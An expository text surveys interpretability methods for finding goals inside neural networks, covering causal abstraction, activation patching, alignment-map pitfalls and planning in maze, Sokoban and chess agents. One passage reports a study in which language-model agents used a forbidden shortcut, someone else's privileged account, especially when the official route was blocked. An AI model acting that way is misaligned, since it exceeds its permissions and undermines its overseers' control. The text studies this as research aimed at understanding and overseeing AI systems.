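Some of the clearest habit-like behaviour in recent tests comes from *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still tried to grasp it at its usual place. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements as before. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the models nearly always went for the original object when the instruction was changed to name a different one. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports the same failure in all 10 episodes with a fine-tuned policy. When the experimenters moved the target instead, the robot grasped it in 3 of 18 episodes and reached for its old location in the other 15.

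Changing the instruction tests whether the words guide the robot, while removing or moving the object changes what the movement achieves. The change was in front of the camera, so these robots had access to the kind of information that the planner lacked in the secretly crossed maze. The fine-tuned policy seems to have learned a fixed layout. Such training, like training with the cheese always in the corner, does not require a network to check where the object is.

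Language-model agents show some sensitivity to consequences. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as submitting a computing job from somebody else's privileged account. Two versions of each task permitted the shortcut, but it helped complete the task in only one of them. The agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless, a difference of 16 runs out of 210 (three per model and task). When the shortcut was forbidden, blocking the official procedure raised the shortcut's use by 15.7 points. The weights were frozen throughout, so the agents were responding at run time to what the shortcut would achieve, though the goal it served was the one in the prompt. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of all the shortcuts counted in the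 study, so the average may not describe the other eight well.

Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition was also a test of this kind, since only the promised prize changed. The prompt stated the prize, so the models had that information, but they wrote no better for a prize they had ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman also looked for differences in the texts, such as length, vocabulary and depth of argument, and none remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

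Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a closer version of the rat experiment, which they have not run. Two identical copies of a language-model agent would learn from rewards how to respond to certain cues, and one would get far more practice than the other. The experimenters would then devalue the outcome, either by telling the agent that it was worthless or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and test the agent without feedback. Another copy would get no training, only a written account of it. If that copy behaved the same way, the result might come from what the model had read about habits. Schulz and Scheuber expect behaviour alone to provide little evidence, because a network can solve such a simple task in many ways. They put more weight on tests that switch off the pathway from cue to response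 inside the network, if researchers can isolate one.

### Passing without a goal and failing with one

A table of responses can pass any finite set of these tests. The first two tests in the tunnel maze need only two entries, one for each picture. As with fresh mazes, success is better evidence against a table when the experimenter picks the changes at random after training. (Whether a complete table would have a goal is a philosophical question, which a later section discusses.)

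A failure to change behaviour is also ambiguous, because the system may have missed the change, misunderstood it, or needed a second attempt. A network may even represent which action is better and still not take it. The language-model agents in *Represented but Not Used* (2026) sometimes repeated an inferior action on a grid although their observations favoured another. Probing showed that the agents' activations could still represent the values of the available actions, and interventions based on those values improved their decisions. Behaviour alone would have suggested that the agents were repeating the action out of habit and had no representation of a better one.

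## Testing for a goal variable inside a network

If a network represents a goal and uses it to choose, then replacing that representation with one of a different goal should redirect the choice. Researchers test this by copying activations from one run of the network into another run. They predict the effect by writing down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and making the corresponding replacement in one of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if every such replacement changes the outputs of both in the same way.

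### Swapping a goal between two runs

Suppose a network receives an instruction, "red" or "blue", and a picture with a red gem on one side and a blue gem on the other. It has to move towards the gem of the named colour. One algorithm for this task stores the named colour in a variable called "goal", finds the side with the gem of that colour, and moves towards it.

In the base input, the goal is red, red is on the left, and blue is on the right. In the source input, the goal is blue and blue is on the left. The network goes left on both inputs. In an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, an experimenter runs the network on the source input and records some part of its activations in a middle layer. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, overwrites the same part with the recorded values, and lets the run finish.

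If the swapped part holds the goal, the rest of the base run combines the goal "blue" with a picture that has blue on the right, so the network should go right. Neither input produces that move by itself, so the swap cannot have just copied the source's answer. If the swapped part holds the chosen action, the swap replaces "left" with "left" and nothing changes.

This pair of inputs does not rule out every other explanation. If the swapped part holds the layout of the gems, the base run combines the goal "red" with a picture that has red on the right, so the network again goes right. Other source inputs separate the goal from the layout. The table shows where the network should go in the same base run, depending on what the swapped part holds.

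| Source input | Part holds the goal | Part holds the layout | Part holds the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal blue, blue on the left | Right | Right | Left |
| Goal blue, blue on the right | Right | Left | Right |
| Goal red, red on the right | Left | Right | Right |

Two goals and two layouts make four inputs, and therefore sixteen pairs of base and source. Swapping a part that holds the goal would produce the move the algorithm predicts for all sixteen pairs. Swapping a part that holds the layout, the action or nothing relevant would produce that move for eight. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network's move matches the algorithm's, here 100% for a part that holds the goal and 50% for the others.

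A probe cannot separate the goal from the action in this way. Suppose one number in a layer encodes the goal and another encodes the chosen side, but later layers use only the second. Probes would recover both with perfect accuracy, but overwriting the goal would not change the move. The network may still have used the goal in an earlier layer to choose the side, so a failed swap in one layer does not rule out that the goal is used in another. If red were always on the left in the probe's training data, the goal and the action would coincide, and a probe trained to find the goal might detect the action instead.

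### Finding the right coordinates

So far the experimenter has known which part of the activations to swap. In a trained network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that answers "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons compute

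h₁ = 0.94 · x₁ − 0.34 · x₂ and h₂ = 0.34 · x₁ + 0.94 · x₂

and the answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable for each input and checks whether both are true. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping the first variable in the algorithm changes its answer to "true". Swapping the first neuron in the network raises h₁ to 0.60 but leaves h₂ at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too low, so the network still answers "false".

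The network does contain the variable, though. Its neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and rotates them forward again, the sum becomes 1.88 and the network answers "true".

A function φ that turns activations into such coordinates, together with a decision about which coordinates stand for which variable, is an *alignment map*. It has to be invertible, so that the experimenter can return to ordinary activations after the swap. For the gem task, the activations the network continues with are

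h* = φ⁻¹(goal coordinates from the source, all other coordinates from the base)

*Distributed alignment search*, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns a rotation to serve as φ:

1. The researcher freezes the network's weights and chooses a layer and the number of coordinates to reserve for the goal.
2. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer y that goes with the source's goal and the base's layout.
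3. The program runs the network on both inputs, rotates the activations, swaps the goal coordinates, rotates back and finishes the base run.
4. It adjusts the rotation to reduce −log p(y | h*), where p is the probability the network now gives to y.
5. After many pairs, the researcher calculates the accuracy:

accuracy = (number of swaps after which the network answers y) / (number of swaps)

A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates the variable needs.

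Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a network that receives two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. People might solve this by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the method found coordinates for both comparisons with 100% accuracy, while an exhaustive search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 60%. In the third layer, the learned rotation did no better than chance. These accuracies were measured on the same pairs of inputs used to fit the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

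Their other experiment shows how a search for a goal variable could mislead. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. For example, "someone in a car" follows from "someone in a taxi". They found coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second", again with 100% accuracy. But within those coordinates they found a representation of each word, and could swap one word independently of the other with 97 to 98% accuracy. The network had stored the two words separately, and later layers still had to compare them. The coordinates in the four-object network did not divide into separate representations like this.

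An apparent goal variable needs the same check. In the gem task, the coordinates might hold only the word "blue". If they hold something more general, an experimenter should be able to take them from a run where the instruction is "the colour of a clear sky" and use them in a run where the instruction is "red".

### Goals that never vary

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that an interchange intervention can only insert values that the network reaches on some actual input. The gem network's goal varies because its instruction does. An algorithm describing a network that receives no instruction and always seeks cheese might also have a variable "goal", but that variable would have the value "cheese" on every input. An interchange intervention could only replace "cheese" with "cheese", which should change nothing, so even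 a neuron with no effect on anything would pass the test with 100% accuracy.

The method can therefore find a target but not a standing goal. The cheese's square differs from maze to maze, so researchers can copy its representation from one maze into another, as they did with the maze agent discussed in the next section. They have no run in which the same network seeks gems instead, so they have no activations from which to copy that goal. Even in the gem network, the method cannot detect the standing goal of going to whichever colour the instruction names, because that goal is the same in every run.

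If a standing goal lies in the weights, finding it requires changing or comparing weights. One could train two copies of a network from the same starting point, rewarding one for reaching cheese and the other for reaching gems, and then transfer parts of the difference between their weights to the cheese-seeker. If a small part of the difference turned it into a gem-seeker that still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, that would be good evidence that the network stores its goal separately from its navigation skills. If only the whole difference had this effect, the goal might be mixed in with those skills, or the two copies might have learned to navigate in different ways.

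Activations are harder to compare across networks than within one, because two networks may encode the same thing in different coordinates. The comparison requires a map between those coordinates, and several maps may fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a fixed pair of causal models, one detailed and one simple, can have more than one valid alignment.

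### Maps that can match any algorithm

Restricting φ to rotations assumes that a network stores each variable along straight directions in the space of its activations. Some networks don't. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, for example, can store a symbol's position in the size of its activations. It is tempting to allow more flexible maps, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction at all, the test stops distinguishing between algorithms. Any algorithm that solves a task then matches any network that solves it, provided that:

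- the possible inputs form a list, even an infinite one, as texts do;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- in every layer, suitable activations could lead to any of the possible outputs;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the correct answer to every input.

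The gem task shows how such a match can arise. Suppose a network has merely memorised the right move for every instruction and picture. Because each input produces different activations, a sufficiently elaborate φ can identify the input, encode its goal in one coordinate and keep a full record of the input in the others. A swap can then combine the goal "blue" with the record of an input whose instruction was "red". No input produces this combination, so nothing in the network determines which activations it should correspond to, and φ⁻¹ can assign it any unused activations that make the network move towards the blue gem. The map then computes where the blue gem lies, and the network only carries out the move.

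The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using small invertible neural networks for φ. One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had a variable for whether the giver is the person named first or second. With the flexible maps, the researchers reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models whose weights were still random. Those models could not do the task, so this result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve it.

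Changes in the results over training suggest that simple maps are more informative. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to get the sentences right after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training. Rotations came close to matching it only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

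Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that a rotation detects something the model learned, while the eight-layer map supplies it, but they say they cannot justify this formally. They also observed that rotations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even a rotation may learn some of the task.

### More than one perfect match

Problems can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) matched variables directly to groups of neurons, without rotations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The gem task has the same form, because the right move depends only on whether the instruction matches the colour on the left.

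"Exclusive or" can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. Méloux and colleagues chose two of them and searched a network that computes "exclusive or" for groups of neurons that matched the steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. When they repeated the search on many networks, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 with two neurons per layer to about 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer matches, perhaps because they had fewer spare neurons.

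These networks are tiny, and a task with four basic inputs does little to distinguish one algorithm from another. Fewer alternative algorithms should fit a language model that has to follow many goals in many settings, but Méloux and colleagues are right that someone would have to show this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement under interventions is not enough to locate each variable in the network.

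Someone who only wants to redirect the gem network can use any match between a goal variable and the network's activations that lets them do so. Such a match is not enough to show that the network has an operative objective, because a second algorithm with no goal variable might fit the same activations equally well.

### Directions the network does not use

A swap can also change behaviour through a connection that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how. Suppose the number u is 1 when the goal is blue and −1 when it is red, but later layers don't use it, so swapping u has no effect. Another number, v, would send the agent right if it rose to 1, but it is 0 on every normal input, so swapping v has no effect either.

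The experimenter now swaps the sum u + v and leaves the difference u − v alone. In the base run, where the goal is red, both are −1. In the source run, where the goal is blue, the sum is 1. Combining that sum with the base run's difference gives u = 0 and v = 1, so the agent goes right. In normal operation, u does not influence the move and v does not depend on the goal, so the experimenter only appears to have found the goal.

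In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine variable may also lie at an angle to the directions that later layers ignore, so a result that involves an ignored direction is not necessarily spurious. They also pointed out that researchers can still use the swap to predict and control the network's behaviour. Both points are fair, but the main worry remains for anyone who wants to know how the network normally chooses.

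Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Parasite Features* that it is enough for one direction to separate the inputs by some feature and an unrelated one to steer the output, so neither has to be idle. They made a Pythia model appear to follow a rule that doesn't exist in English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). Their map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. With this map, swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the other verb form. Rotations alone had weaker effects, although the paper proves that they can also produce such *parasite features* under stricter conditions.

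That rule is implausible for a real model, but another of their examples comes from a published benchmark. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, replacing its carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers used the slightly extended map to find two dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B that behaved this way. They then deleted both dimensions from the model's activations. Accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Other components may have made up for the loss, but the model evidently did not need those two dimensions to add.

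The difference was also visible when the researchers plotted how the output changed as they moved activations around in the two dimensions. For an ordinary feature (whether the subject is singular or plural), each sentence already lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. The parasites' inputs all lay in a region where the output did not change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that steered the output.

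The gem task illustrates why it helps to vary the layout between tests. If the red gem were always on the left and the blue gem on the right, a parasite that connected an unused record of the goal to a direction that steers left or right could be mistaken for a goal variable. Tests with the blue gem on the left would reveal the difference, because the parasite would still send the agent right for "blue".

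### Which matches to believe

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality theorem and its consequence that, in a minimal sense, such a network implements every algorithm for its task. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough standards, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. But they argue that not every such match is explanatory, because we usually want an explanation to cover behaviour we have not yet seen. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of faces are alike in the same way. If the child has learned to compare the pictures in each pair, the child should also succeed with pictures of arrows. An algorithm attributed to a network should support similar predictions.

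An experiment in an appendix to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports this. The original tests on Pythia models used the same names in the sentences for fitting the map and the sentences for evaluating it. When Sutter and colleagues kept the two sets of names separate, even the flexible map failed on the random network. On the trained network, the flexible map remained perfect and a rotation still did fairly well. The flexible map's earlier perfect score on the random network had apparently depended on being tested with names that were also used to fit it.

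Flexible maps can also memorise their training data. In the task with four objects, Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that only copies the first object and leaves all comparisons to the end. Their map's training accuracy never exceeded 55% when they fitted it to 1.28 million swaps, but it passed 99% when they fitted it to 1,000.

Untrained networks are a useful comparison for rotations as well. When Geiger and colleagues applied their method to small untrained networks, accuracy did not improve. It did rise when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because the search had so many random directions to choose from. Language models have very large layers, so a high score for a goal variable means little unless it is compared with the score that the same search gets on an untrained copy.

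Another safeguard is a stricter limit on the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. That would prevent a map from creating a parasite by amplifying a faint signal until it steers the output, but it wouldn't exclude the parasites that rotations can produce. A strict limit may also miss a variable that the network uses. That risk seemed modest for language models in 2025, when Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. They did expect that researchers would have to deal with more complex representations.

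Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that researchers have not agreed on which definition of abstraction suits which situation. They propose a stronger one, in which each step of the algorithm has to correspond to an identifiable piece of the network's computation. For the gem task, swapping the goal would still have to redirect the agent, but some set of components would also have to compute the side from the goal and the layout. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

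New inputs do not expose every false match. The parasites in the verb and addition tasks kept working on held-out test inputs because the directions they connected were stable features of the models. Deleting the dimensions gave the clearest sign of a problem in the addition task, and a goal variable should be tested the same way. If the gem network still finds the right gem after someone removes the supposed goal from its activations, it either has another copy of the goal or never relied on the one removed.

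## Interventions on agents that solve mazes and puzzles

Game-playing networks suit such experiments because their apparent goal changes position from one game to the next. Mini and colleagues copied the position of the cheese from one run of their maze network to another, and other teams have since run similar experiments on networks that play Sokoban and chess.

### Which way the mouse turns

Mini and colleagues first tested the network's behaviour in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 where the cheese lay outside the top-right block used in training and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a *decision square*. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

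To find out what tipped the choice, they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. Many of the eleven features they considered rise and fall together, so a feature's weight could change sign depending on which mazes and other features went into the regression. Three features kept their sign throughout:

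- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

All three distances have negative weights, so the mouse is less likely to go for cheese that is far away or far from the corner. Together they predict the outcome in 82.4% of unseen mazes. Leaving out the distance to the corner lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point.

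The straight-line distance to the cheese is the oddest of the three, because a mouse trying to reach the cheese in as few steps as possible would ignore it. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. The evidence across networks is mixed. Among 13 networks trained with cheese blocks of different sizes, including this one, the weight on straight-line distance was negative in nine, zero in three and slightly positive in one.

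"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Its regression, which predicts from features of the maze whether the agent reaches the cheese, would fit equally well if the network had a single goal that traded closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner, or if it had only a collection of small tendencies. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the network's internals.

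### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers, which process a picture by applying the same small filters at every position. About halfway through, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, each of which can be laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found eleven with high values where the cheese was.

They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the values of these eleven channels with their values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. If the channels recorded only the cheese's position, the second figure would have been 0%, so they must also carry other information that affects the moves.

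A control experiment suggests that this other information matters a good deal. The team measured how much a swap changed the probabilities of moves, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels have a larger effect when the cheese has moved, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of their average effect remains when the cheese is in the same place. The average may understate the role of the cheese, since it weights decision squares the same as squares in the middle of a corridor.

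The team could also redirect the mouse by manually setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to +5.5. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation, but it sometimes ignored that location too, especially when it was far from the route to the top-right corner. When the team copied in the eleven channels' activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

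To measure this control, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led straight to it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for an edit to all eleven channels. At 0.647 per step, the chance of walking ten steps without deviating is only about 1%. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese, but the hand-made edits may just be poor imitations of the activations that real cheese produces.

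### Seeing cheese and seeking it

An edit could work by changing where the network registers cheese or how strongly it seeks it. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. Adding it had no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

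This looks like an edit to the agent's perception. If the vector represented a desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should make the agent pursue the cheese more strongly, unless that pursuit is already at its maximum.

The team made a second vector by comparing a maze with a version altered so its paths reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. They suggest that the vector raises the priority of the corner, but it might equally make the network detect a reachable corner. When they applied both edits at once, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner.

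Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". They are redundant because several channels track the same cheese, and distributed because no single place in the network holds all the information. Neither property counts against a single objective, since a network can store the same objective in several places. Both make the objective harder to change, because editing one copy leaves the others intact. Retargetability means that the mouse can use its navigation skills to reach a different square. This supports something like Carlsmith's slot, in which the destination is at least partly separate from the means of reaching it.

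The network's tendency to move toward the corner is a bigger problem for the idea that it has a single objective. This tendency survives edits to the cheese channels, and nobody has found a quantity inside the network that represents the value of the cheese relative to the corner. Mini and colleagues found a representation of a target that influences the network's moves along with something else. Their experiments did not locate what makes the network favor reaching the cheese.

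### Sokoban and the search for plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each stands on a marked square. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. The game therefore rewards thinking ahead, and it lets researchers distinguish several things that an agent might represent. An edit to each should have a different effect:

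| What the experimenter edits | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The target | Push the box to a different square, by a route it works out itself |
| The plan | Push the box along the inserted route, even if a better one exists |
| The transition model, which predicts what each move leads to | Make plans that fail, such as pushing a box through a wall |
| The objective by which it compares plans | Choose differently among the same workable plans |

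Most of this research concerns DRC, a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 and trained by model-free reinforcement learning. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel has one number for every square of the board. The layers carry information over from one move to the next, and the network runs through all three of them three times before each move. Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels when they made it wait before moving, which suggested that it used the extra time to plan.

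In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plan by training probes to predict, for each square, which direction a box would next leave in and which direction the agent would next enter from. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, and it did far better than a probe that received the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to marked squares. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes abandoned one that ran into an obstacle. When the team made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions came to match its later moves more closely. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) uses the same probes on newer Sokoban networks and finds a more complete plan at the start in a model with four layers per step than in one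 with two.

To test whether the agent acts on its plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route to a marked square. They edited the activations to encode "never" for the squares on the short route and a move along the long route for that route's first square. Edits to the third layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of trials on the first set and push the box along the long route in 80.6% on the second. Edits using random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials. The agent followed an inserted route that was worse than its own, so these activations hold a plan that it acts on.

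Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. Their evidence for evaluation is the weakest, because it consists mainly of examples in which a route changed. A network could drop a blocked route without having any general measure of how good a route is.

### No sign of a value for each plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish a plan, which they define as a sequence of future actions, from search, which they define as producing several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing the plan with the highest value. They found strong evidence of a plan in a DRC network. A probe predicted 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead, and on hard levels they could change a box's direction to at least one alternative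 in 82.5% of cases.

They also looked for the values of different plans in the network's activations. Linear probes on the whole board's activations explained 97.7 to 99.7% of the variance in the network's own value estimate. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41 to 79%, and the team found no pattern in which these probes picked out the values of competing plans. The team suspects that the whole-board probes just count the squares the agent will step on, since each step lowers the reward by 0.1 and this count nearly determines the total reward. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not choose between plans by comparing their values. Failing to find such values is weak evidence, because the network could store them in a form that a linear probe misses.

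Other results from the same study suggest that something besides the plan also directs the agent. Edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end tended to fail. When the team forced a roundabout route for four steps on a nearly empty board and then stopped intervening, the network found a shorter route and took it. So an inserted plan controls the next few moves, while the tendency to get boxes onto marked squares persists and produces a new plan. Whatever sustains that tendency is a better candidate for the objective than the plan.

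The agent's representation of its chosen destination is a plausible place to look for its objective. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which marked square would receive a box next, but editing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's actions accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when they counted the best of several alternatives. The probe was also fairly inaccurate, so a better one might allow more effective edits. This evidence suggests that it is much easier to steer the agent by editing its representation of the route than by editing its representation of the destination.

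The study also shows that inferring objectives from behaviour can mislead. Early in a level, the agent often walks in a circle and returns to where it started, although every step reduces its reward. Most of this pacing is a way to gain time for planning. The agent's plan improved about 60% faster per step during the circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. In networks trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles. An observer fitting a reward to the agent's moves might instead conclude that it likes walking. This is a concrete example of Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's reward from its planner, and here the network's internals helped to resolve the ambiguity.

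### How a route starts, grows and disappears

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a DRC network, found that probes were unnecessary. It labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right at some point. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

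The team tested the labels by erasing what a channel had carried over from earlier steps, while letting it recompute what it could from the latest board. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. The cut was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, so the number of channels alone does not explain the difference. Edits to the box-movement channels made the agent take an alternative action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than edits based on the earlier probes, which had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. Edits to channels that hold just the next move succeeded in about 99% of cases, but they reveal little about planning because they replace the decision after the network has made it.

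Because single channels represent the routes, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the planning method from the weights:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and marked squares switch on path channels beside them. This starts one piece of route at the box and another at the marked square.
2. Other filters, the *plan extension kernels*, copy a high value to the next square in the direction of travel. Pieces that start at a box grow forwards and pieces that start at a marked square grow backwards. Filters for turning a corner are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.
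3. Walls and marked squares contribute negative values, which stop the route from growing through or past them.
4. If a route runs into a wall, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. The route fades, and an alternative that it had suppressed can grow instead.
5. Where two routes for the near future cross or compete, each direction's channel inhibits the others. The strongest one survives.

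Several interventions support this account. When the team made the negative values at a wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit stopped a route from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" inhibit each other, two competing routes both stayed active. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously failed beyond 15 by 15.

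The extension kernels encode where a push will take a box, and the negative values mark impossible pushes. Together they are part of a transition model that the network learned without being given one. The description is incomplete because twenty-one channels have no clear label, and the team can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan. Four other networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels.

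### What makes one route win

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and argue that the path channels also act as a learned value function. High values spread from the marked squares and negative values from obstacles, and the network chooses the strongest route. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, and that they have located both its planning process and its value function.

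Their experiment shows how this value function differs from the reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so the shorter of two routes to the same square earned more. The values in the path channels, however, do not fall as a route gets longer. The trained network still usually takes the shorter route, and an observer would reasonably include a penalty for long routes in the network's descriptive objective. Short routes tend to be selected because the pieces grow at a limited speed, so a short route connects sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. If both ends grow by one square per update, a route of 7 squares is complete after 4 updates and a route of 13 after 7.

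The team gave the longer route a head start by setting the network's initial activations so that a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 each lacked only two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had a higher activation because of its straight run. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one lacked two, the network chose the short one. The network therefore does tend to prefer short routes, but it does not do this by measuring the lengths of finished routes and picking the shorter one.

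Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how explicit an objective has to be. The network develops alternative routes, drops those that fail and selects among the rest, which is a form of search. Hubinger and colleagues also required the system to represent an objective function explicitly. A route's strength in this network depends as much on how well it connects and how straight it runs as on how good its result would be. The aim of getting boxes onto marked squares enters through the filters that start routes at those squares. In that respect, the network resembles the hand-written planner from the maze example, which represented the cheese's position but had the instruction to start counting there only as a line of code.

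Ngo and colleagues' looser test fits the network better. It requires a policy to select behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes, and the network predicts where pushes lead and builds its routes towards marked squares. There is good evidence for a plan and for part of a transition model, and some evidence for a local measure for choosing between competing routes. No one has yet found an objective that could be edited to make the agent prefer a different kind of outcome, such as boxes in the corners.

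### A chess network that sees the winning move

Some game-playing networks have a separate estimate of value, so researchers can ask whether the networks act on it. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) slightly changes what a game agent observes and shows that its value estimate depends strongly on its inventory of tools and materials, as a measure of progress. The agent's policy may still choose actions without using this estimate.

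Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, uses a network that outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the game's result. The engine normally combines these outputs in a search like AlphaZero's, but the network also plays well without search, by making the move it rates most probable. Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that, in puzzles the network solves without search, it represents the move it will make after its opponent's reply and uses this to choose its current move.

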